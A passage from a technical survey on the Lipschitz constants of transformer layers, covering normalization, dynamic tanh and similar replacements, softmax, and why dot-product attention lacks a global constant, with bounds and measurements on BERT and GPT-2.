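as long as the denominator is larger than $\sqrt\epsilon$. At width 4,096 with $\sigma=1$, a ball of radius 1 gives 1.016 and a ball of radius 32 gives 2. From a radius of about 64, which is the length of the centered token itself, only the global bound is left. In a deep network the balls grow from layer to layer, so the early layers decide whether the later ones can use the small constant.

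Emadi identifies the largest ratio $\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sigma$ over the tokens as the quantity to measure, but does not measure it. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives indirect evidence about the size of $\sigma$ in real models. It plots the inputs of layer normalization against the outputs in a trained vision transformer. About 99% of the points lay in a central, roughly linear range, but some inputs were above 50 or below −50. One entry of 50 among 767 entries near zero already gives $\sigma\approx1.8$, and so a local constant of about 0.55. The paper also reports that deeper layers tend to have larger standard deviations, which makes normalization less steep there. Within a layer, the slope varies between tokens and is steepest for those with the smallest variance. These results do not rule out a rare token with nearly equal entries, which a global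 certificate has to allow for.

The worst case is milder when changes are measured relative to the size of the token. Budzinskiy and colleagues show that, without $\epsilon$, a small relative change in a token never causes a larger relative change in the output of RMS normalization, to first order. The layer has a large derivative near zero only because a fixed step is a large relative change for a tiny token. Layer normalization can amplify a relative change by a factor of $\|x\|/\|z\|$, where $z$ is the token $x$ with its mean subtracted. This factor is about 100 for a token with mean 100 and standard deviation 1, because subtracting the mean removes most of the token's length but may not reduce the error.

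The simplest way to lower the global bound is to increase $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.01$ the bound is 10, and the normalized output for a token with variance 1 shrinks by only 0.5%. In *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, Baek (2025) tried to limit rounding errors in a small vision transformer by raising $\epsilon$ during training, up to 0.01, in layers that a warning indicator flagged. The runs lasted only 195 steps, and the loss near the end changed by about 0.01, which Baek considers a small stabilizing effect. Baek restored the original $\epsilon$ afterwards, so the final networks kept their original Lipschitz bound.

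The indicator is a poor guide to steepness. It multiplies the ratio of variance to $\epsilon$ by the width and the rounding precision, and flags tokens for which the product is below 1. For 32-bit numbers, width 96 and $\epsilon=0.00001$, it would flag any token with variance below about 0.88, even though the local Lipschitz constant can be close to 1 there.

### Bounded outputs

Normalization has a large Lipschitz constant, but it bounds the size of its output. The normalized vector $z/\sigma$ has squared length $d(\sigma^2-\epsilon)/\sigma^2$, which is less than $d$, so every output token lies within $\sqrt d\,\max_i|\gamma_i|$ of $\beta$, whatever the input. The same holds for RMS normalization.

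The next layer then needs a Lipschitz bound only on this ball. For example, after a normalization with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, every entry lies between $-\sqrt d$ and $\sqrt d$, so at width 4,096 the slope of $x^2$ is at most 128. The normalization contributes its own factor of 316, so the bound for normalization followed by squaring is $128\times316\approx40{,}000$, which is finite but large. Dot-product attention benefits in the same way.

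The outputs are also bounded, so even in the steep region, two outputs at this width are never more than 128 apart. For input changes larger than about 0.4, this limit is tighter than the estimate of 316 times the input change.

### Centering without division

The division causes the steepness, so one remedy is to leave it out and keep only the centering:

$$y=\gamma\circ Px+\beta.$$

This map is linear and needs no $\epsilon$, and its Lipschitz constant is at most $\max_i|\gamma_i|$. LipsFormer, a vision transformer from 2023, uses this layer multiplied by $d/(d-1)$, which is 1.0013 at width 768. LipsFormer also changes the attention, the residual connections and the initialization, so its results don't show how centering alone affects accuracy.

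Centering loses the bounded output, since doubling the token doubles the result. Related experiments suggest that this loss is serious. Zhu and colleagues replaced every normalization layer in a vision transformer with multiplication by a trained number $\alpha$, followed by the usual $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The network reached 61.0% accuracy on ImageNet and then diverged. They did not subtract the mean, but subtracting it would not have limited the size of the tokens either.

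### Dynamic tanh

Zhu and colleagues proposed a replacement that has both a small constant and a bounded output. Dynamic tanh, or DyT, acts on each entry separately:

$$y_i=\gamma_i\tanh(\alpha x_i)+\beta_i ,$$

with one trained number $\alpha$ per layer. The Jacobian is diagonal with entries $\gamma_i\alpha\,(1-\tanh^2(\alpha x_i))$. These are largest in absolute value at $x_i=0$, so the Lipschitz constant is exactly

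$$|\alpha|\max_i|\gamma_i| .$$

At the usual starting values $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=1$, this is 0.5.

If we vary one entry $x_i$ of a token and hold the others fixed, RMS normalization maps it to $\sqrt d\,x_i/\sqrt{x_i^2+C}$, where $C$ is the sum of the other entries' squares plus $d\epsilon$. This is an S-shaped curve with slope $\sqrt{d/C}$ at zero, so it becomes steep when $C$ is small. An elementwise replacement avoids this by keeping $C$ constant, which decouples each entry from the others. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMS normalization by this kind of decoupling, and finds that the inverse-square-root curve treats outliers more like normalization than tanh does.

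In two trained image models, Zhu and colleagues found that the learned $\alpha$ correlated strongly with one over the standard deviation of the layer's inputs. So the global Lipschitz constant of DyT is roughly the local constant of normalization at a typical token. Unlike layer normalization, DyT cannot enlarge an unusually small token. For the entries 0.01 and −0.01, layer normalization returns about 0.95 and −0.95, while DyT with $\alpha=0.5$ returns 0.005 and −0.005. Nothing caps $\alpha$ or $\gamma$ during training, so a certificate must use their final values.

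Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried many such functions in the same vision transformer in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* and chose Derf, which uses the error function $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x+s)$ with a trained shift $s$. The table shows ImageNet accuracy and the constants the formulas give for $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha>0$.

| Layer | Lipschitz constant | Bounded output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
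| Layer normalization | $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ | yes | 82.3% |
| tanh (DyT) | $\alpha$ | yes | 82.5% |
| erf with shift (Derf) | $1.13\,\alpha$ | yes | 82.8% |
| linear, clipped at ±1 | $\alpha$ | yes | 82.2% |
| arcsinh | $\alpha$ | no, grows slowly | 82.2% |
| linear | $\alpha$ | no | training failed |

In *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant*, Qi, Wang and Zhang (2023) argue that layers with large Lipschitz constants, including normalization layers, are more likely to make training unstable. The table doesn't support this as a general rule. The layer with by far the largest constant trains well, while a linear layer with a small constant fails unless it is clipped. Controlling the size of the output seems to matter more here than limiting the worst-case slope.

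### What dynamic tanh costs in language models

Zhu and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. The final losses with DyT were within 0.01 of those with RMS normalization. To achieve this, they had to add a trained scale after the embedding layer and tune the starting value of $\alpha$ for each model size. The smallest model used 0.8 in the attention blocks and 0.2 elsewhere, and the largest used 0.2 and 0.05. DyT worked less well as a replacement for batch normalization in ResNets.

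Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, found much larger differences in smaller runs. In a model with 64 million parameters, DyT lowered the validation loss by 27.3% with 1 million training tokens and raised it by 18.8% with 118 million. In a model with 3.78 billion parameters, it raised the loss by 27.9% with 118 million tokens. Verma attributes this to tanh restricting what the network can represent, which helps when the network would otherwise memorize a small dataset and hurts when data is plentiful. In the smaller model, 49% of the tanh inputs were in the flat part of the curve with 1 million tokens, compared with 23% with 118 million. Two of six Llama-style runs failed to train.

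These runs had at most 1.84 training tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter model of Zhu and colleagues had almost 29, but their largest model had only about 3 and still matched RMS normalization, so the amount of data probably does not fully explain the difference. The tuning of $\alpha$ may also contribute. Verma found that raising $\alpha$ steadily reduced the penalty at 118 million tokens. Since the Lipschitz constant is proportional to $\alpha$, the better models in that comparison may also have had looser bounds, unless $\gamma$ shrank to compensate.

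*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) also reports fragility: vision transformers with Derf are more sensitive to depth and initial weights than normalized ones, especially at larger $\alpha$. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) argues that nothing guarantees stable training with DyT at scale, and makes the range of the tanh depend on each token's statistics again. The scale then varies by token, so the constant $|\alpha|\max_i|\gamma_i|$ no longer applies.

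### Removing normalization after it has done its work

A network can also train with normalization and lose it along the way. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, replace RMS normalization with

$$g\,\frac{\gamma\circ x}{r}+(1-g)\,c\,\tilde\gamma\circ x ,$$

where $\tilde\gamma$ is a second trained scale. The gate $g$ is 1 early in training and then falls gradually to 0. What remains is a fixed diagonal map with Lipschitz constant $|c|\max_i|\tilde\gamma_i|$, which one can merge with the next linear layer, as with batch normalization in inference mode. They set $c$ to a weighted average of $1/r$ over the tokens seen early in training. The worst-case slope $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ thus gives way to a typical one.

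Removing all normalization layers except the last raised validation loss by about 0.7 to 1.5% in language models with 1 to 30 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Removing all of them raised it by 0.8 to 1.8%, excluding one outlier run. Text generation became up to 1.18 times faster. These models are tiny by current standards, but Baroni and colleagues had already removed layer normalization from the larger GPT-2 by fine-tuning in 2025.

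The last normalization layer proved harder to remove because it fixes the scale of the final token's vector, and therefore of the scores. Without it, once the correct answer has the highest score, training can always lower the loss by lengthening that vector. Kanavalau and colleagues saw the scores grow rapidly until they added a penalty that keeps the vector's length near a target. Rescaling the scores leaves the certified radius unchanged, so this growth does not improve the certificate.

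## Why dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant

In a transformer, self-attention combines tokens, while normalization and feed-forward layers treat each token separately. Self-attention replaces each token with a weighted average over the whole sequence, and it computes the weights from the tokens themselves. Kim and colleagues proved that the layer as a whole has no finite Lipschitz constant, even though an average cannot be larger than the largest vector in it and the softmax function that produces the weights has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2.

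### Queries, keys, values and heads

Self-attention multiplies each token $x_i$ by three trained matrices to get a query $W_Qx_i$, a key $W_Kx_i$ and a value $W_Vx_i$. The queries and keys only determine the weights, and the values are what the layer averages. Each pair of tokens gets a score, the scaled inner product of one token's query and the other's key:

$$u_{ij}=\frac{(W_Qx_i)^\top(W_Kx_j)}{\sqrt{d/H}} .$$

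Softmax turns the scores of token $i$ into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output for token $i$ is the weighted average of the values:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{e^{u_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{u_{ik}}},\qquad f_i(X)=\sum_{j=1}^n P_{ij}\,W_Vx_j .$$

Scores of 1, 0 and −1, for example, give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A layer usually runs $H$ of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own three matrices and an output of width $d/H$. It then concatenates the outputs and multiplies them by a fourth matrix, $W_O$. Models that generate text also apply a mask, which limits the average for token $i$ to the first $i$ tokens.

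### Softmax has constant 1/2

Let $p$ be the softmax of a score vector $u$. Differentiating gives $\partial p_i/\partial u_i=p_i(1-p_i)$ and $\partial p_i/\partial u_j=-p_ip_j$ for $j\ne i$, so the Jacobian is

$$J=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top .$$

With two equal scores, the softmax Jacobian has entries $\pm\frac14$ and multiplies the direction $(1,-1)$ by 1/2. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, it multiplies the same direction by only about 0.02. Softmax is steep when two large weights are nearly equal and almost flat when one weight is close to 1.

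Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the Lipschitz constant is 1/2 in every norm of the form $(\sum_i|v_i|^r)^{1/r}$ with $r\ge1$, the family usually called $p$-norms. The absolute values in row $i$ of the Jacobian sum to

$$p_i(1-p_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}p_ip_j=2p_i(1-p_i)\le\tfrac12 .$$

The largest such row sum is $\|J\|_\infty$, which equals $\|J\|_1$ because the Jacobian is symmetric. The inequality $\|J\|_r\le\|J\|_1^{1/r}\|J\|_\infty^{1-1/r}$ then gives the same upper bound for every $r$ in between.

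For $r=1$ and $r=\infty$, the slope is exactly 1/2 whenever one weight equals 1/2. For the other norms, with more than two scores, it only approaches 1/2, because reaching it would require weights of $(\frac12,\frac12,0,\dots,0)$ and softmax never outputs an exact zero. Two scores of 0 and eight of −20 give a ratio of 0.49999995.

In the Euclidean norm there is a shorter proof, which *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) uses. For any vector $v$,

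$$v^\top Jv=\sum_ip_iv_i^2-\Big(\sum_ip_iv_i\Big)^2 ,$$

which is the variance of a random number that equals $v_i$ with probability $p_i$. By Popoviciu's inequality, a variance is at most a quarter of the squared range. The entries of a unit vector differ by at most $\sqrt2$, so the variance is at most 1/2. The same expression appears in the proof for attention, but with the tokens in place of the unit vector.

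Nair lists nine earlier works that use 1 as the constant, among them the paper by Gouk and colleagues, and one that uses 1/4, which is too small to be a bound. The Euclidean value of 1/2 was already known. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) derives it from row and column sums, and it also follows from an older inequality by Böhning, which *Let's Make Block Coordinate Descent Converge Faster* (2017) quotes. Nair extended the result to all these norms and proved that no smaller constant works. Nair also made small random changes to the attention scores of two language models and recorded the largest ratio of output change to input change, which was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B, so the steepest part of softmax occurs in trained models.

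### Why this does not bound the layer

To apply the composition rule to attention, we would also need a Lipschitz bound for the scores. A score is a product of two tokens, and like $x^2$ it has no finite Lipschitz constant. A small step in $x_i$ changes the score $u_{ij}$ in proportion to $x_j$. Softmax passes on at most half of this change, but the layer then multiplies the resulting change in the weights by the tokens again, so the output change can be proportional to the square of the token size. Brau and colleagues give a similar informal argument that the weights the layer applies to its input change with the scores, unlike the fixed weights of a linear layer.

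This argument makes the result plausible but doesn't prove it. The function $\tanh(x^2)$ has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.11, although $x^2$ has none, because tanh flattens out faster than $x^2$ gets steeper. Softmax flattens out too, because large tokens usually have scores that are far apart, so one weight is close to 1 and the others hardly change. Luo and colleagues attribute the lack of a global constant to the growth of the known upper bounds with the size of the input, but an upper bound can grow even when a finite constant exists. A proof requires inputs with large tokens at which softmax is still steep.

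### The proof for tokens with one entry

Kim and colleagues first prove the theorem for tokens that are single numbers. Let $a=W_QW_K\neq0$ be the score weight, and set $W_V=1$. The scores are then $u_{ij}=a\,x_ix_j$. The output of token $i$ is $m_i=\sum_jP_{ij}x_j$, and the variance of the tokens under its attention weights is $\mathrm{Var}_i=\sum_jP_{ij}x_j^2-m_i^2$.

The derivative of the output $f_i$ with respect to its own token $x_i$ has three parts:

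- Through the query, $x_i$ affects every score, and $u_{ij}$ changes at the rate $a\,x_j$. The softmax Jacobian turns this into a contribution of $a\,\mathrm{Var}_i$.
- Through the key, $x_i$ affects only its own score $u_{ii}$, which contributes $a\,P_{ii}\,x_i(x_i-m_i)$.
- Through the value, $x_i$ contributes its own weight $P_{ii}$.

Together,

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\,\mathrm{Var}_i+a\,P_{ii}\,x_i(x_i-m_i)+P_{ii} .$$

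Now set $x_i=0$. Every score of token $i$ is then zero, so every weight is $1/n$, however large the other tokens are. The middle term vanishes, which leaves

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_n)+\frac1n .$$

This is the ordinary variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit because the other tokens can be arbitrarily far apart. One entry of the Jacobian is therefore unbounded, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. This result requires at least two tokens, because with only one the attention weight is always 1 and the layer is linear.

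The output for a zero token is the unweighted average of the sequence. Moving that token slightly away from zero shifts weight towards the tokens on one side. When the tokens are far apart, their scores separate quickly, and the shift in weight moves the average further.

### Tokens 0, s and −s

Take three tokens $0$, $s$ and $-s$ with $a=1$. Their variance is $2s^2/3$, so the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is

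$$\frac{2s^2}3+\frac13 .$$

This is 1 for $s=1$, 67 for $s=10$ and 6,667 for $s=100$.

The growth comes from the tokens, not from softmax. Moving the first token by $\delta$ changes its scores by $\delta\,(0,s,-s)$, a vector of length $\sqrt2\,s\,\delta$. At equal weights, the softmax Jacobian multiplies this vector by 1/3. Averaging the tokens contributes another factor of $\sqrt2\,s$, so the output changes by $2s^2\delta/3$. A smaller constant for softmax would not remove the factor of $s^2$.

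The next table keeps the other two tokens at 100 and −100 and moves only the first one.

| First token | First output | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6,667 |
| 0.01 | 57.5 | 4,244 |
| 0.05 | 99.3 | 68 |
| 0.1 | 99.995 | 0.46 |

The output stays between −100 and 100, but changing one token by 0.05 is enough to move it from the middle of that range almost to one end. For larger $s$, the output rises higher over a smaller change in the token.

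These numbers also give a proof without derivatives. Moving the first token from 0 to $1/s$, with the others fixed, changes the input by $1/s$ in every $p$-norm, because only one entry changes. For large $s$ the first output moves by about $0.575\,s$, so the ratio of output change to input change is at least about $0.575\,s^2$. This exceeds any proposed constant once $s$ is large enough.

### How special the steep inputs are

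For most sequences, the local Lipschitz constant stays bounded as the tokens grow. Castin and colleagues fix a sequence and multiply all its tokens by a growing number $R$. If each token has a single highest score, the attention weights converge to 0 and 1 exponentially fast, and the local Lipschitz constant tends to a limit of at most $\|W_V\|_2\sqrt n$, which does not depend on $R$. The sequences that violate this condition have measure zero. One example is $(0,1,-1)$, where all scores of the first token are equal.

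This doesn't weaken the theorem, since a Lipschitz constant has to cover the worst input and the inputs near it. In the table, every first token between −0.01 and 0.01 gives a derivative above 4,000. For a sequence near an exceptional one, the derivative eventually settles as $R$ grows, but $R$ may have to be very large first.

Keeping tokens away from zero is not enough to make the layer Lipschitz, because two different keys can have the same inner product with a nonzero query. Take the tokens $(1,0)$, $(2,s)$ and $(2,-s)$, with plain inner products as scores and $W_V=I$. The first token has scores 1, 2 and 2, so the second and third tokens each get a weight of 0.42. The derivative of the second entry of the first output with respect to the second entry of the first token is about $0.84\,s^2+0.16$, or roughly 8,450 for $s=100$. In their proof, Castin and colleagues describe the exceptional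 sequences as those with repeated tokens or with a token that the score matrix maps to zero. This description omits sequences like the one above, which exist when tokens have two or more entries, but these also have measure zero, so the result stands.

### What the theorem covers

Kim and colleagues prove the result for every $p$-norm and every token width. For wider tokens, the covariance matrix $C$ of the tokens replaces the variance. With $A=W_K^\top W_Q/\sqrt{d/H}$, the derivative of one head at a zero token is

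$$W_V\,C\,A+\frac1n\,W_V ,$$

and the entries of $C$ have no upper limit. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d/H}$ only rescales $A$. In the example with $s=100$, a factor of 1/8, which corresponds to heads of width 64, reduces the derivative from 6,667 to 834, but it still grows with $s^2$.

For several heads, they argue that the layer's output is a linear combination of the heads' outputs, so it cannot be Lipschitz if a single head is not. This step needs the mild extra condition that the heads' contributions don't cancel. For example, if two heads have identical matrices and $W_O$ subtracts one output from the other, the layer always outputs zero. At a zero token, all heads have uniform attention weights, so the growing part of the derivative is a sum of terms $W_O^{(h)}W_V^{(h)}\,C\,A^{(h)}$, where $W_O^{(h)}$ is the part of $W_O$ that acts on head $h$. This sum grows with $C$ unless the terms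 from different heads cancel exactly, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

Adding bias terms doesn't make attention globally Lipschitz either. A query bias $b_Q$ moves the steep point from $x_i=0$ to a token with $W_Qx_i+b_Q=0$, which exists whenever $W_Q$ has full rank, as almost every matrix does. A key bias has no effect, as Castin and colleagues note, because it adds the same number to all scores of a token, which doesn't change the softmax output.

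With a causal mask, the outputs from the second token onwards still have no global Lipschitz constant. If the first token is $s$ and the second is 0, the second output is their average, and for $a=1$ its derivative with respect to the second token is $s^2/4+1/2$, which grows without bound as $s$ grows.

Kim and colleagues also checked the result numerically. When they searched for inputs that maximize the norm of the Jacobian, the norm diverged. They also tried to invert the residual map $x+c\,f(x)$ by fixed-point iteration, which works when the branch $c\,f$ is a contraction. Here $f$ was an attention layer with eight heads and random weights, and $c$ was 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. They set one of 64 tokens to zero and drew the others at random, and the iteration failed to recover these inputs. They conclude that the map is not invertible in practice, although a failed iteration does not prove that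 no inverse exists. They also warn that training can become unstable when some tokens are close to zero and others are large.

### Bounded inputs

The theorem rules out a constant that holds for all sequences, but attention is still Lipschitz on sequences whose tokens stay within a fixed radius $R$. Its derivatives are continuous, so they have a maximum on any such set. In the scalar case, for instance, the variance is at most $R^2$.

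A certificate therefore needs a Lipschitz bound over a set that contains every sequence the attention layer can receive while the network's input stays within the certified ball. If a normalization layer comes just before the attention, its bounded outputs provide such a set. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) instead studies the local Lipschitz constant of each attention block. Kim and colleagues changed the layer by replacing the inner products with squared distances. They point out that a layer can be Lipschitz on a bounded set and still have a constant too large to be useful.

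## Bounds for dot-product attention when inputs are bounded

If every token has Euclidean norm at most $R$, as after a normalization layer, the Lipschitz constant of dot-product attention is finite but can grow with the sequence length $n$. For example, RMS normalization with $\gamma=1$ gives $R=\sqrt d$, or about 27.7 at width $d=768$.

For one attention head with score matrix $A=W_K^\top W_Q/\sqrt{d/H}$, no score can exceed

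$$\kappa=\|A\|_2R^2$$

in absolute value. All the bounds below depend on this number.

### A bound that grows with the square root of the length

Castin and colleagues prove that in the Frobenius norm the Lipschitz constant on such sequences is at most

$$\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|_2\,\Big(\|A\|_2^2R^4(4n+1)+n\Big)^{1/2}.$$

To see where the terms come from, change the tokens by small vectors $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n$ whose squared lengths sum to 1. Write $m_i=\sum_jP_{ij}x_j$ for the average of the tokens under the attention weights of token $i$. As in the scalar case, the output of token $i$ changes in three ways:

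- Through the query it changes by $W_VC_iA\,\varepsilon_i$, where $C_i$ is the covariance matrix of the tokens under the weights of token $i$. Tokens in a ball of radius $R$ have a covariance of norm at most $R^2$, so this part has length at most $\|W_V\|_2\,\kappa\,\|\varepsilon_i\|$.
- Through the keys it changes by $W_V\sum_jP_{ij}(x_j-m_i)\,x_i^\top A^\top\varepsilon_j$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this has length at most $\|W_V\|_2\,\kappa\,\big(\sum_jP_{ij}\|\varepsilon_j\|^2\big)^{1/2}$.
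- Through the values it changes by $W_V\sum_jP_{ij}\varepsilon_j$, which has length at most $\|W_V\|_2\big(\sum_jP_{ij}\|\varepsilon_j\|^2\big)^{1/2}$.

Now square these lengths and add them up over all outputs. The query part contributes $\kappa^2$. In the other two parts, each $\|\varepsilon_j\|^2$ appears with the factor $\sum_iP_{ij}$, the total attention that token $j$ receives. This total can be as large as $n$, if every token puts all its weight on token $j$, and that is the source of the length factor. The inequality $(a+b+c)^2\le3(a^2+b^2+c^2)$ then gives

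$$\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|_2\sqrt{\kappa^2(n+1)+n}.$$

The published theorem has $4n+1$ where the proof yields $n+1$, so the stated bound is correct but up to twice as large as necessary.

One can also skip the last inequality and simply add the norms of the three parts. If $c$ is the largest total attention that any one token can receive, this gives

$$\|W_V\|_2\big((1+\kappa)\sqrt c+\kappa\big),\qquad c\le n,$$

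which is never larger than the bound with the factor $\sqrt3$.

To bound attention with several heads, Castin and colleagues multiply each head's bound by the norm of its part of $W_O$ and add the results. The stacking rule can give a smaller bound. With 12 heads of equal bound and an orthogonal $W_O$, it gives $\sqrt{12}\approx3.5$ times the bound of one head, compared with 12 times for the sum.

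### A bound without the length

If we repeat every token of a sequence ten times, attention still computes the same averages. This suggests that the constant should not grow with $n$ forever. Castin and colleagues make the idea precise by treating a sequence as a probability distribution over tokens. Using a 2023 calculation by Borjan Geshkovski and colleagues, they obtain the bound

$$\|W_V\|_2\,(1+3\|A\|_2R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|_2R^2},$$

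which holds for every length.

The exponential arises because all scores lie between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, so no attention weight can exceed $e^{2\kappa}/n$ and no token can receive more than $e^{2\kappa}$ total attention. Substituting $c\le e^{2\kappa}$ into the sum of the three norms gives $\|W_V\|_2\big((1+\kappa)e^\kappa+\kappa\big)$, which also does not depend on $n$ and has half the exponent.

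The table compares the bounds for $n=100$ and $\|W_V\|_2=1$.

| Bound | $\kappa=1$ | $\kappa=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Castin and colleagues, as stated | 39 | 347 |
| The same with $n+1$ in place of $4n+1$ | 25 | 175 |
| Castin and colleagues, length-free | 30 | $1.5\times10^{10}$ |
| Sum of three norms, with $c$ at most $n$ and $e^{2\kappa}$ | 6.4 | 120 |

At $\kappa=1$, the length-free bound is the looser of the two after the correction to $n+1$, although the formulas as stated give the opposite order. At $\kappa=10$, the length-free bound is too large to be useful. Measurements by Castin and colleagues imply that $\kappa$ is at least about 100 in the pretrained language models BERT and GPT-2, where the length-free bound exceeds $10^{89}$.

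Such a bound can still be useful in a proof. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) use this distribution view of attention in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* to show that a fixed transformer can take in only a limited amount of new information from its prompt, however long the prompt is.

### The masked version

With a causal mask, the three-part argument goes through unchanged, and here Castin and colleagues do state the smaller constant:

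$$\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|_2\,\Big(\|A\|_2^2R^4(n+1)+n\Big)^{1/2}.$$

For the length-free case, the paper gives the same formula with a mask as without one. This cannot be right for small $\kappa$. With $A=0$ and $W_V=I$, the formula gives a Lipschitz bound of 1. But for two tokens the outputs are $x_1$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$, so moving the first token by $\delta$ moves the outputs by $\delta$ and $\delta/2$, a total distance of about $1.12\,\delta$. The proof compares the two sequences one position at a time and omits the effect of an early token on all later averages.

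A length-free bound does exist, with larger constants. The weights of token $i$ are now at most $e^{2\kappa}/i$, so the key and value parts are at most multiples of running averages of the $\|\varepsilon_j\|$. Hardy's inequality states that taking running averages at most doubles the Euclidean length of a sequence of numbers. This gives

$$\|W_V\|_2\big((2+4\kappa)e^{2\kappa}+\kappa\big).$$

### Is the growth real?

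An upper bound that grows like $\sqrt n$ doesn't show that the constant does. Castin and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound for $W_V=I$. Suppose that $A$ has real eigenvalues, the smallest being $\gamma_{\min}$ and the largest $\gamma_{\max}$, and let $\gamma=\max(-\gamma_{\min},\,\gamma_{\max}/8)$. Then the Lipschitz constant on the ball is at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-2R^2\gamma}} .$$

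If $n\le1+e^{2R^2\gamma}$, this is at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$.

The proof uses a sequence in which all tokens but the first attend mostly to the first. Let $u$ be a unit eigenvector for a negative eigenvalue $-\gamma$, and set the first token to $Ru$ and all the others to $-Ru$. Each of the others then has a score of $R^2\gamma$ with the first token and $-R^2\gamma$ with the rest. If $e^{2R^2\gamma}$ is much larger than $n$, nearly all of their weight goes to the first token. Moving that token by $\delta$ then moves $n-1$ outputs by about $\delta$ each, for a combined change of about $\sqrt{n-1}\,\delta$. For positive eigenvalues, a similar construction uses $Ru$ and $Ru/2$, but the scores are closer together, which leads to the factor 1/8.

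The condition on $n$ matters in practice only when scores are small. It allows up to 8 tokens when $R^2\gamma=1$ and up to 485 million when $R^2\gamma=10$. Castin and colleagues report values of $R^2\gamma$ between roughly 100 and 1,000 for pretrained BERT and GPT-2 on real text, so the condition holds for those models at any realistic length.

The lower bound has no factor $\kappa$, though, while the upper bound grows like $\kappa\sqrt n$. At $\kappa=100$ that is a large gap. Castin and colleagues close it only for very long sequences, with $n$ near $e^{2\gamma R^2}$, where the constant is at least about $\tfrac12\gamma R^2\sqrt n$. But both factors can also occur together at an ordinary length. Let

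$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=I,\qquad R=10,$$

so that $\kappa=100$. Take one token $(7.12,\,7)$ and 100 copies of $(6.4,\,-7)$. Each copy has a score of 45.6 with the single token and 41.0 with every copy, and since $e^{4.6}\approx100$, it gives half its weight to the single token and half to the copies together. If we raise the first entry of the single token by a tiny $\delta$, each copy's score with it rises by $6.4\,\delta$, which shifts $1.6\,\delta$ of weight towards it. The second entries are 14 apart, so each of 100 outputs moves by about $22\,\delta$, or $224\,\delta$ in total. The published bound for this case is 3,486, and the sum of the three norms is 1,115. The constant is therefore at least 224, and the better of the two bounds is at most five times too large.

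### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues also measured the local Lipschitz constant of attention layers on real text. The Jacobian is too large to write down, so they used power iteration, which needs only the Jacobian's products with vectors. They cut *Alice in Wonderland* and a set of news articles into sequences of 2 to 100 tokens, with ten sequences for each even length, and recorded the inputs to the attention layers of BERT and GPT-2.

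The local constant grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$ in BERT, with and without a causal mask, and in a randomly initialized GPT-2. From 2 to 100 tokens, this is an increase by a factor of 2.7, compared with 7.1 for $\sqrt n$. On real text, the layer therefore becomes more sensitive as sequences get longer, but more slowly than in the worst case.

They then built inputs on the pattern of the lower bound, with one token set apart from all the others. On these inputs the constant grew like $\sqrt n$, the worst-case rate. The two trained BERT models reached this rate with tokens of about the usual length (15.5 and 21.5). The untrained GPT-2, which had random weights, needed tokens of length 100, and the constant grew more slowly with smaller ones. Its real tokens had a length of 27.7, so it is unclear whether it can reach the worst-case rate at ordinary token lengths.

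In pretrained GPT-2, however, the Lipschitz constant could grow faster than $\sqrt n$, because the typical norm of the tokens entering attention changed with the sequence length. Castin and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's learned position vectors. This doesn't violate the theorem, which compares sequence lengths at a fixed $R$, but it shows that the effect of sequence length can't be predicted from $n$ alone.

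BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019, and 100 tokens is a very short sequence by current standards. Later measurements cover a large vision transformer, the image-processing part of a more recent multimodal model, and a new language model early in training. But they test other bounds, so we can't tell from them whether the $n^{1/4}$ rate continues at modern lengths.

### A bound from the computed attention weights

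The bounds so far have to allow for every possible pattern of attention. For a given input we can compute the actual weights, and *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* uses them. Write $P$ for the matrix of attention weights, $X$ for the $n\times d$ matrix of tokens, and $J_i=\mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top$ for the softmax Jacobian at the weights $p_i$ of token $i$. The local Lipschitz constant at $X$ is then at most

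$$\|W_V\|_2\Big(\|P\|_2+2\,\|X\|_2^2\,\|A\|_2\,\max_i\|J_i\|_2\Big).$$

The first term is the value part, and the second covers queries and keys together.

The norm $\|J_i\|_2$ is small not only when one weight is close to 1, but also when the weights are spread evenly over many tokens. To avoid computing it exactly, the paper proves that

$$\|J_i\|_2\le p_{(1)}\big(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}\big),$$

where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights of token $i$. For 100 equal weights this gives 0.01, which is exact, while Nair's row sums give 0.0198. In ViT-L, a large vision transformer, the new estimate was on average 3.5% too high and the row-sum estimate 85% too high.

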